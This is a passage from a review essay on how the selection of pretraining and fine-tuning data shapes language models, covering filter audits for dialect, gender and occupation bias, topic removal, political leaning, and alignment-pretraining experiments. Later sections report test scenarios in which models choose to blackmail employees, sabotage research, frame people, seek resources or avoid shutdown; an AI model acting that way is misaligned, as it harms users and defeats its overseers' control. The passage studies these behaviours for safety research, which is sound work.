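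Some exclusions don't depend on performance. Reflection AI removed sexual content and sensitive personal information from Beam's pretraining text to reduce safety risks. Even if training on people's medical records would raise a model's scores, that would be a poor reason to include them.

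## Whose writing do the filters remove?

Web authors cannot find out that a filter dropped their pages, and developers seldom know who wrote the pages they drop. Most of the evidence comes from audits, in which researchers rerun a filter on text whose authors or subjects they can identify. An audit may measure how much the filter removes of the writing by a group or of the writing about it. The results can differ, since a filter might drop every page that insults gay people and nothing that gay people wrote, or keep the insults and drop everything gay people wrote.

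### School newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of GPT-3's quality classifier on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. They had no data on individual students, but they matched schools to census data on the surrounding area. For 968 schools, they estimated how the average score varied with each feature of the school or area, holding the others constant.

Scores were higher in cities and in places with expensive homes and many graduates, but no single feature made much difference. The average score rose by one percentage point with a doubling of local home values, a 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees, or a 14-point rise in the urban share of the population. Public schools scored 1.5 points above private ones. All the features together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

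Small differences can add up, though. By these estimates, articles from a school in an entirely urban county would score about 13 points more than those from a school in an entirely rural county if homes near the urban school cost eight times as much and the share of graduates there were 50 points higher. Under the rule OpenAI used to pick pages for GPT-3, a page scoring 0.43 is twice as likely to be included as one scoring 0.30.

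The comparison between schools did not control for topic, so students in richer areas may score higher partly because they write more about national politics. Topic mattered a great deal in a separate test on 12,100 essays from an English exam for foreign learners. The classifier scored essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are 67 points above essays on the comparison topic. The examiners' marks correlated only weakly with the classifier's scores (0.12). Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

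### Website owners

*AboutMe* collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used programs to extract the owners' interests, locations and, for individuals, occupations from those pages. It then ran one other page from each site through ten filters, six for quality and four for detecting English.

The quality classifiers mostly sorted pages by subject, which favoured some occupations over others. When the team used a GPT-3-style classifier to drop the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, home inspectors lost a third of theirs. When the team kept only the top tenth, 38% of news correspondents' pages remained. A classifier trained on Wikipedia alone gave its highest scores to pages by sopranos, conductors and composers, and some of its lowest to pages by wedding planners. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all the classifiers.

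Gopher's rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', although the team had expected organisations to do better because they can pay editors. Also contrary to the team's expectations, a country's scores had no significant relationship with its GDP.

One language detector removed East Asian pages 2.4 times as often as pages from northern Europe, although every page in the study had already passed a first test for English. Some of the Asian pages included a translation alongside the English text. Others were in English but contained names of people, places and products that the detector classified as another language.

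### A word list and a dialect

C4's list of bad words removed documents in some varieties of English far more often than others. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared the corpus with a version made without the list. They classified each document's variety of English with a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. It includes words whose offensiveness depends on the speaker, such as a slur that many Black Americans have reclaimed.

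The labels are rough, because a model trained on tweets assigned them to web pages, and a dialect is only a clue to who wrote something. African American English makes up 0.07% of the documents in C4, and by the same figures it would have made up about 0.11% without the list, so the list was not the main reason for its scarcity. Most such writing was already missing before the list was applied, or the model failed to detect it.

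C4 dates from 2019, but *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that African American Language is still often underrepresented and misrepresented in modern open corpora. Ziems and colleagues wrote in 2026 that quality filters often exclude whole communities. Their evidence comes mostly from audits by Gururangan, Dodge and the *AboutMe* team, none of which tested the classifiers used to filter DCLM or FineWeb-Edu.

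### Missing before the filters run

Some writing never reaches the filters. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 51.3% of C4's pages were on servers in the United States. Nigeria, which has tens of millions of English speakers, had 0.03% as many pages as the United States. The true gap is probably smaller because sites often use foreign servers, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the gap to be small. Guillory's point about the literary canon applies here, since developers can choose only from what people have had the means to write and publish.

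About 3.5 million people speak Lombard in northern Italy and southern Switzerland, but most seldom write it, and they have no agreed spelling. In *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) hand-checked a sample of 100 texts from each of several corpora. HPLT 3.0, a recent web collection, lists 1.6 million texts as Lombard, but only 12% of its sample was usable. Most of the rest was in other languages, including neighbouring ones such as Romansh and Piedmontese.

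In CulturaX, another web collection, 7% of the sample was usable. The other 93% was boilerplate, almost all of it short, bot-generated Wikipedia entries about towns and public transport stations. The web collections all contained almost no real text in the eastern varieties of Lombard.

Samples of 100 give only approximate percentages, but the shortfall is far too large to be due to chance. A developer who relied on the language label would mistakenly think that HPLT 3.0 covers Lombard well. The problem comes from scraping and language detection. A better quality filter could remove the mislabelled texts but couldn't supply the missing ones.

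### The books that models know

Researchers have also looked for signs of selection in finished models. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 571 works of fiction. They took 100 short passages from each book, each containing one character's name and no other names, blanked out the name, and asked the model to fill it in. Always answering "Mary" would have been right 0.6% of the time. One of the researchers tried the task using only the passages and got none right.

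| Books | Names GPT-4 got right |
|---|---|
| Novels published before 1923 | 24.4% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% |
| Pulitzer Prize nominees | 2.6% |
| Fiction in English from outside the US and UK | 2.0% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% |

Literary prestige made little difference, since GPT-4 did barely better on the Pulitzer nominees than on the novels by Black authors. It did best on books whose text appears often on the web. Its accuracy correlated with the number of Google results for phrases from the book, at 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones. So popularity and expired copyright probably explain more of the pattern than any filter does. Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024) caution that a model may recognise a book without having memorised its text, so a correct answer does not prove that the whole book was in the corpus.

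Toro Isaza and Kopp (2025), in *The Literary Canons of Large-Language Models*, asked four models to name or recommend books, using labels such as "fiction", "classic" and "global literary canon". They collected 30,302 title-author pairs. *Pride and Prejudice* was the most frequent title for all four models. Of the authors named, 52% were American and 20% British, and men came up 1.6 times as often on average as women. When the prompt asked for a global canon, only 15% of the authors came from outside the West, or 20% counting those who also had a Western nationality.

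Whether these lists are narrow depends on the comparison. Women made up 41% of the authors, compared with 5% on Harold Bloom's list of 26 canonical writers and 16% on William Bennett's 1984 list. Of the American authors, 77% were white, compared with 58% of the American population and 89% of the authors whose books American publishers released in 2018. All the prompts were in English, and all four models came from American companies. The study also couldn't separate the effects of pretraining text from those of fine-tuning, so it provides little evidence about filters.

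### Sentences about women and men

Audits of who appears in a corpus need a different method from audits of who wrote it, because a newspaper profile of a woman may have a male author. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) first surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models, from BERT to DeepSeek-V3, to see how developers removed harmful text. They found eight kinds of method, but the reports for ten models or model families, including GPT-4 and Claude, did not mention any. Few developers had tried to limit the effect of filtering on vulnerable groups. One exception was the Allen Institute for AI, which had checked Dolma's toxicity classifier on several dialects of English.

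They then tested seven filters on five samples of web pages from August 2024, each with about 100,000 documents. A program found people's names in the text and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. "Post-colonial" here covers people from former colonies and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the share of sentences about each group that five of the filters removed.

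| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list, as in C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3% |
| HateBase list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference set | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, Reddit-linked pages as reference set | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

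The word list removed more sentences about women because it mostly catches sexual vocabulary. Its five most frequent matches were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among Western women in the sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, but it was not among the five most common for Western women in the whole sample. Men's occupations were much the same in the removed sentences as in the whole sample.

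The quality classifiers measure how closely text resembles a reference set, which has little to do with sex or abuse. The one based on Reddit-linked pages kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those the harm filters had flagged, so the removal of abuse does not explain why it disproportionately removed text about men. Stranisci and Hardmeier do not establish what lowered that text's scores. Gururangan and colleagues had found that politics and sport, which probably feature men more often, raise a page's score, so subject matter may not be the cause.

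Removal rates can also mislead readers about what remains. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. By these figures, the word list would lower that share to 21.2%, while the classifier based on Reddit-linked pages would raise it to 24.7%. Neither filter comes close to correcting the imbalance in the original web pages, at least among people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry.

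### Transgender people, and what human readers would keep

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran sentences mentioning people's gender or origin through four pretraining filters and three guardrails. A guardrail is a separate model that screens what users type and what a finished model writes. Four of the seven systems flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender (non-transgender) people.

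Only one of those four systems, the Shutterstock word list, is a pretraining filter. It flagged 48.5% of cisgender mentions and 76.8% of transgender ones. The other three are the guardrails, which don't determine what enters a corpus. No other pretraining filter showed a similar increase, and the HateBase list flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones (3.5% against 5.7%).

The rates are so high because the team calculated them only for sentences that at least one filter had flagged, which also makes the ratios hard to interpret. Suppose the filters flag 10% of all sentences about one group and 5% of those about another, and the word list flags half of the first batch and three quarters of the second. The list then seems to affect the second group more, although it removes 5% of all sentences about the first group and only 3.75% of those about the second.

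The figures are also inconsistent. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four filters' rates would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77.3%. The word list also flagged an oddly high 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central America, perhaps because a batch of very similar pages dominates that part of the sample.

Two linguistics students, interns on the project, read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They could also explain what harm keeping or removing it might do. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged. However, the team had picked many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them. These are probably the doubtful cases, so the students might have kept a smaller share of a random sample.

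The students gave the same answer 85% of the time. Allowing for chance, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it gave practical information, such as how to examine a wart. Similar sentences could get opposite verdicts. An advertisement for webcam performers counted as degrading to sex workers, while one for call girls in Hyderabad counted as making them visible.

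### Does removal protect people?

A developer could reply that removal often helps the groups concerned. Much web text about women and minorities is pornographic or abusive, and a model that learns from it may reproduce it. Some evidence supports this. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's word list removed a larger share of documents mentioning sexual orientation than of those mentioning race or ethnicity. But in a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they found that only 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones were inoffensive or non-sexual. Stranisci and Hardmeier likewise accept that losing some of the sentences about women is not necessarily bad. *AboutMe* points out that some authors may also be glad to be left out, because they never agreed to let anyone train on their work.

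But these filters are not very good at finding abuse. In a sample of 100,000 documents that C4's list had removed, only 31% fell into largely sexual categories, and others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. People can also be hateful without using any word on a list. One guardrail classed 2,948 sentences as toxic or demeaning after all four pretraining filters had let them through, though guardrails also misclassify text. The quality classifier based on Reddit-linked pages let harmful sentences through more readily than others, so someone who wants to protect women from abusive text has no reason to choose it.

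The reply is weakest when the removed text is by the group rather than about it. Removing an ordinary page in African American English because it contains a word its author uses among friends protects nobody. Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on such a corpus to work less well on text from and about minorities, but they did not train a model to test this. They recommend that developers stop using blocklists on web text altogether.

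## How far does the choice of texts fix a model's values?

An audit can show which texts a filter removes, but not how those texts would have changed the model. To learn that, researchers have to compare two models trained on text that differs only in the selection they want to test. Pretraining is expensive, so few teams outside large companies have done this.

The answer also depends on what people mean by values. Those who worry about a model's values usually have in mind its opinions and conduct. Its opinions are the positions it takes on divisive questions, such as immigration. Its conduct is what it does when it has a choice, such as whether it deceives a user to reach a goal. A filter's effects are clearest, though, on a model's knowledge, meaning what it can state or work out correctly. Knowledge is also easier to test.

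### Removing a subject

In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers tried to stop models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They listed about 6,000 terms that seldom occur outside discussions of that biology and removed every pretraining document containing at least two of them, about a tenth of the total. In midtraining, they used a small classifier to decide which of the documents flagged this way to drop. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter, and kept everything else the same.

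The filtered model scored close to chance on about 1,200 multiple-choice questions covering background knowledge for such work, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests. When the team fine-tuned the filtered model on 300 million tokens of papers from the field, including the kind the questions came from, it improved but still scored below the unfiltered model. By contrast, a safeguard the team added to a finished model broke down after a little further training, even on ordinary Wikipedia text.

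The filtered model could still use such information when someone supplied it. With the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, it answered questions about that paper nearly as well as the unfiltered model. A developer who connects a filtered model to a search engine therefore restores some of the ability that filtering removed. Researchers at Anthropic describe a more flexible method, which confines sensitive knowledge to modules that a developer can switch on or off.

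Removing whole documents discards good passages and can still miss unwanted material in the documents that are kept. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version, the training procedure ignored those tokens when adjusting the model. In another, it also replaced them with a blank so that the model never saw them.

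Replacing the tokens worked best. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When Rathi and Radford removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced their performance in biology and had no noticeable effect in other subjects. Its effect on medical knowledge grew with the size of the model.

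Removing a subject from the training texts can make it easier to teach a model to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions, and the model that had never seen medical tokens refused twice as often as the unfiltered one, while hardly ever refusing ordinary requests by mistake. They think it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. In line with this explanation, the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. This shortcut would not work for toxic text, because its words also appear in harmless sentences. There, by contrast, a model that had seen some 4chan text was easier to steer away from abuse than one that had seen none.

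Filtering by whole documents did not bring the same benefit. That model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Medicine is a good subject to filter out of training texts because it has its own vocabulary. Dishonesty and a preference for lower taxes have no distinct vocabulary, so a developer can't expect a similar filter to remove either from a model.

### Political opinions

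The best evidence on opinions comes from comparing finished models with the text they learned from. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) studies Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open models whose corpora do not overlap. It samples English documents from each corpus, excluding collections of code and mathematics, and uses two language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

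| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3 pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3 midtraining) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2 pretraining) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia pretraining) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 fine-tuning, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
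| Olmo 3 fine-tuning, preference pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

More than 93% of the documents in every set were neutral, and most of those had nothing to do with politics. The true imbalance may be larger than the table shows, because when the sorting method was tested on news articles that people had labelled, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

To measure the models' opinions, the team used 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One says that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. Each model responded to every statement 2,160 times, in different wordings and with different instructions. The team turned the answers into a score for each of eight policy issues, from −1 for consistent opposition to 1 for consistent support. It scored the training documents on the same issues:

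document score = (supporting − opposing) ÷ (supporting + opposing)

If 75 documents support a stricter migration policy and 25 oppose it, the score is 0.5.

The two sets of scores matched closely, with an average correlation of 0.88 over seven pairings of a model with a dataset, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was lowest for Pythia, at 0.66, and was not statistically significant because many of that model's answers were unusable. The base version of Olmo 3, before any fine-tuning, had a correlation of 0.92 with its pretraining corpus.

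It is tempting to conclude that the models got their opinions from these texts. They may well have done, but the correlation doesn't show it. Each figure rests on only eight points, one per policy issue. The corpora also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the four used before fine-tuning. If a model correlates at 0.92 with one corpus, and that corpus at 0.96 with another, then the model's correlation with the second corpus can't be lower than

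0.92 × 0.96 − √((1 − 0.92²)(1 − 0.96²)) ≈ 0.77.

So Olmo 3 would also correlate highly with a typical rival corpus that it was not trained on. The figures cannot separate the influence of a model's own training data from that of anything else that makes English text and English-language models lean the same way. Correlation also does not depend on scale, so a model could take much stronger positions than its corpus and still score above 0.9. Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, judged which policies each document supported, and any leaning it shares with the tested models could have inflated the correlations.

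Ceron and colleagues say that the link is associative and does not establish that changing the data would change the model in proportion. Testing that would require training the same model on the same corpus with a different political mix. They cite experiments in which fine-tuning slightly shifted models' leanings, but these are evidence about a later stage of training.

The makers of RefinedWeb, The Pile and Dolma 3 selected texts by quite different methods, but all three corpora lean the same way on all eight issues and differ only in how strongly. Ordinary filtering therefore seems to leave the political leaning of web text mostly unchanged. Developers who wanted a different leaning would probably have to select texts for their politics.

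### Stories about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* did change the corpus, which makes it the most direct test of whether texts shape conduct. Pretraining data contains a great deal of writing about AI, including science fiction about machines that turn on their makers and research papers that warn of deception. A model that learns from these texts how AI systems behave may behave the same way when a user addresses it as an AI system. Researchers call a model misaligned when it acts against the intentions of its developers and users.

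The team compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters. The first learned from ordinary web text and reused the pretraining of the unfiltered model from the *Deep Ignorance* study. For the second, the team used blocklists to remove documents about AI in general, or about intelligent machines and other non-human characters portrayed as evil, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The lists caught 9.3% of the pretraining documents, which the team replaced by repeating other text. The other two models learned from the unfiltered text plus machine-written documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described them behaving well.

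The team tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios based on articles, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose whether the successor will follow the developers' specification or be secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The bad option always offers the AI some advantage, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

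The added documents were news reports, lectures, research papers, stories and film plots that described similar situations. The team had thousands of them written for each of the 2,671 scenarios based on articles and podcasts, and none for the 1,503 based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before fine-tuning.

| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
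|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Texts about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added texts about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added texts about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing the existing discussion. The team points out that the AI in the good examples often considers the harmful option and gives reasons for rejecting it, whereas the filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about such situations.

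With two options, choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. The ordinary model picked it 45% of the time, which is close to chance, so it may have had little consistent tendency either way. Stories of bad AI raised the rate to about 50% on one set of scenarios and had no effect on the other, which is weak evidence that such stories make a model worse. The drop from 45% to 31% after filtering is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI has some effect. But the blocklists removed general discussion of AI as well as negative portrayals, so the negative portrayals may not explain the drop.

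The fall to 9% is too large to explain in this way. It also held for the textbook scenarios, so the model had not just memorised answers to situations it had read about. The textbook scenarios were not completely new to it, though, because they had the same format, author and kinds of risk.

### What survived fine-tuning

The team then fine-tuned all four models in the same way, following the published recipe for Olmo 3. The advantage from pretraining on good examples persisted. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on good examples chose the misaligned action in 9% of the article-based scenarios, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

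The model trained on stories of bad AI scored worst before fine-tuning, but afterwards it chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text, with or without the prompt. The team suggests that bad conduct is easier to train out of a model that has seen a lot of it, as with the 4chan text. But when the team added the stories later in training, some of the resulting models stayed worse even after fine-tuning.

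Timing also mattered for the good examples. Adding about half a billion tokens of them at the very end of pretraining worked almost as well as adding about ten times as many throughout. After fine-tuning, the model that got them at the end chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that got them throughout. Xing and colleagues' work on junk posts also suggests that timing matters, since the text that did lasting harm there came last.

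Fine-tuning did not always help, and it made the model trained on good examples slightly worse. The team attributes this to the safety examples in the Olmo 3 recipe, which mostly teach a model to refuse harmful requests from users, while the scenarios were about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself.

These results have large limitations. In the tests, models chose between two described actions, which is much easier than carrying one out over many steps with real tools, something models of this size can't do. A model might pick the honest option in a test and still deceive someone during a long task. The team could do only one training run for each version, and it left out reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards success. Most leading developers now rely heavily on this method.

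The added texts were also commissioned from other models, which wrote nearly 15 million documents about the very dilemmas that the test would cover. A filter could not have selected anything like them. Only the 31% therefore shows what developers can achieve by choosing among texts that people have already written, since the 9% depended on commissioned text.

### Criteria for fine-tuning data

Developers have more control over fine-tuning, because they can decide what each example should teach. They use example answers (demonstrations) and pairs of better and worse answers (preference data), and some also use documents written to explain a published statement of values.

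Dolci-Instruct, the open dataset behind the instruction-following version of Olmo 3, contains demonstrations and preference data. *Alignment Pretraining* reports using a version with 2.15 million demonstrations covering chat, science, instruction following and safety. About 150,000 of these (7%) concern safety and come from three existing collections. Anyone can read these examples and work out that the selectors took safety to mean mainly preventing misuse.

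The recipe builds its preference pairs with a method called delta learning, in which a stronger model typically writes the preferred answer and a weaker model writes the other. An answer is therefore preferred mostly because a more capable model wrote it, so that model's habits and opinions come along with its skill. The dataset has no politics category, yet left-leaning demonstrations outnumber right-leaning ones by more than six to one.

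Anthropic has a document it calls a constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain how the company turns it into training examples. Claude takes one section at a time and invents a situation where a user wants help with a difficult problem, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated work. It drafts the user's message, improves it, and writes a reply under instructions to follow the constitution. It then rereads the exchange alongside the section and rewrites the reply to fit the section better.

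The last step, the final rewriting, mattered most. The team tested models on fictional scenes in which an AI could blackmail an employee, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A model trained on the finished examples misbehaved about 1% of the time, compared with 19% when the team skipped the final rewriting.

The constitution is an explicit criterion, since anyone can read it and compare a reply with it. But a model both writes the text and applies the criterion, and people see only a small share of the results.

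### Teaching the answer or the reason

Anthropic had first tried a simpler method, generating thousands of scenes resembling the test and keeping only those in which the AI did the right thing. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the test scenes before training on about 10,000 of these examples, and in 15% afterwards. Kutasov and colleagues were surprised that the rate fell so little, because every example had shown the right choice in a very similar situation.

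Training on generated examples in which the AI also explained the ethical reasons for its choice cut the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much text cut it to about 1%. The examples in which Claude advises users had much the same effect with only 3 million tokens, about one twenty-eighth as many. In those examples, the user faces the dilemma and the AI has nothing to gain, so they look much less like the test. The model trained on them also did better in a broader audit of its conduct.

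Training a model on examples that closely resemble a test does not always improve its behavior more widely. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on examples close to a test for blackmail, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in that test. A developer who relied on the test alone would have missed that, in unfamiliar situations, the model misbehaved far more often than later models that Anthropic trained by other methods.

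The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of admirable AI characters, much as in the pretraining experiment. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Documents worked better than the same material written as questions and answers, at least for teaching the model what the constitution contains.

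Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that fine-tuning had taught the model to associate good conduct with the character called Claude, and that in situations fine-tuning did not cover, the model relied on what it had learned about AI from the web during pretraining. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

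All of this evidence comes from one company testing its own models, mostly of two sizes. The team says it cannot rule out dangerous behavior in situations its tests don't cover, and that it cannot fully explain why documents work better than conversations.

Others at Anthropic are less optimistic about training of this kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. That fits what happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had a more encouraging result in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, where AI systems designed fine-tuning methods and data to correct ten known failures, such as flattery and deception. The best fixes carried over to tests the systems had not trained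 on. But public benchmarks already measure these failures, which are probably easier to correct than a general disposition.

### Removing the bad examples

In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that deleting bad demonstrations from a model's training data often does surprisingly little to stop it from learning bad habits. At Google DeepMind, they studied unwanted traits in a version of Gemini, Google's model, that had been fine-tuned only on demonstrations. The model was confused about the date, for example, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test.

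Engels and Nanda traced both traits largely to the teacher model, which had written the example answers. For certain small groups of prompts, deleting the examples left the traits in place, but keeping the prompts and having a different model write the answers removed the traits. As in the pretraining experiment, adding better text did more than removing bad text. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the remaining examples carry the traits. But developers have reason to record which model wrote each answer, even when the text looks harmless, because that record may be a better warning than anything a reader could find in the answer itself.

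*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that screening each document for harmful content does not guarantee that a model trained on them will be safe. Developers who have checked all their texts therefore still have to test the model.

### Is "fixes" the right word?

The choice of texts comes closer to fixing a model's knowledge than its values. A model that has read almost nothing about a subject can't answer questions on it, and an outsider needs a lot of text and computing power to change that. But anyone can get around the selection by putting the missing information in a prompt.

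The choice of texts influences a model's conduct but does not fix it. The good examples in the pretraining experiment left a tendency that outlasted fine-tuning, and the team reports that it also survived further training on harmless material. But the examples did not protect the model against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly unsafe examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. A later developer with a small set of bad examples could presumably undo much of the earlier work. The people who choose the texts also can't always foresee the result. The team did not foresee, for example, that stories of bad AI could leave a model better behaved after fine-tuning.

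The choice of texts gives a model tendencies rather than fixed values, and later training can strengthen, weaken or merely hide them. Those tendencies can be large. About 1% of the training text was enough to cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, so a developer can't reasonably dismiss the selection as a technical detail just because it doesn't settle the outcome.

The evidence is thinnest for quality classifiers, the filters that developers use most. None of these experiments compared the honesty or kindness of models trained on texts chosen by different classifiers. The closest result is from Longpre and colleagues, who found that filtering for quality had the unintended effect of making models' output more toxic. No one has yet run a pretraining experiment to measure how much the selection of texts affects a model's political opinions.

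## Who decides today what goes into training data?

Staff at AI companies make most of the decisions about what goes into a training corpus. But they can choose only from texts that web archives, publishers and other developers make available. Some owners and governments also try to influence what a model learns.

### Company staff

Research teams set the filters and the mixture for pretraining. The Olmo 3 team derived most of its mixture from test scores, while staff at Reflection AI chose among candidate rules and marked example pages as good or bad. Papers like theirs list their authors but generally don't say who made the final decision on a threshold. Baack notes that leading developers increasingly disclose nothing about their pretraining data, citing competition, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

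Fine-tuning involves more people, but few of them have a say in the standards. The data workers who write and rate examples follow the developer's instructions, and according to an explainer from the Mozilla Foundation, their jobs are often insecure. OpenAI acknowledged that this process fitted GPT-3 to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people" rather than to human values more broadly.

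Managers can overrule researchers and data workers. Someone whose page a filter has dropped usually can't appeal to anyone.

### Published statements of values

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long statements of how their models should behave, which they also use in training.

Anthropic released the current version of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) in January 2026. The document describes itself as the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude, and Anthropic aims to make all other guidance and training consistent with it. It lists five people as authors, along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Amanda Askell, one of the two lead authors, is Anthropic's head of personality alignment, according to *Scaling Laws*, a podcast about the document (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026).

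Claude writes training examples from Anthropic's constitution, and *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company also uses the document to rank responses. Whoever edits a passage of the constitution can therefore change many fine-tuning examples without editing any of them directly.

Anthropic can revise Claude's constitution when it chooses, and Askell and colleagues expect important changes. They give Anthropic's "official processes for legitimate decision-making" the final say in disagreements about Claude's safety, subject to government regulation. They mention internal safeguards against misuse of those processes and hope to make these safeguards easier for outsiders to trust. They also accept that the constitution is not fully neutral between ethical views. They aim for value judgements that a wide range of people can live with, but Anthropic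 decides whether it has met that aim.

Critics have asked for firmer commitments. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to promise to consult at least Askell and the latest Claude Opus model on every change, and to say publicly if it overrides either. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* argues that much of the wording is deliberately vague, so a lot depends on how Anthropic trains models to follow it. It asks the company to publish at least an overview of that process.

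OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Dozens of people have written parts of it. The company says public feedback has led to many changes, but outsiders have no vote on the text.

OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", because it describes the behaviour the company wants and leaves out the training recipe. It usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what the company's models currently do. When training teaches a model something that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and may fix it by changing the model or the Spec. Changing the Spec is sensible if it was badly written, but it also lets OpenAI change the standard it is judged by.

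A user can show that a model's answer conflicts with either document. A reader can use a library's selection policy to argue that the library should stock a particular book, but nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can use these documents to argue that a particular training example should be included. Neither document tells staff which web pages to keep for pretraining.

### An owner who wanted a different corpus

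Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, proposed a much more drastic intervention in pretraining data. In a post on June 20, 2025, he said that the next version of xAI's model, Grok, would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and that the company would then retrain the model on the result (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*). Musk complained that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage".

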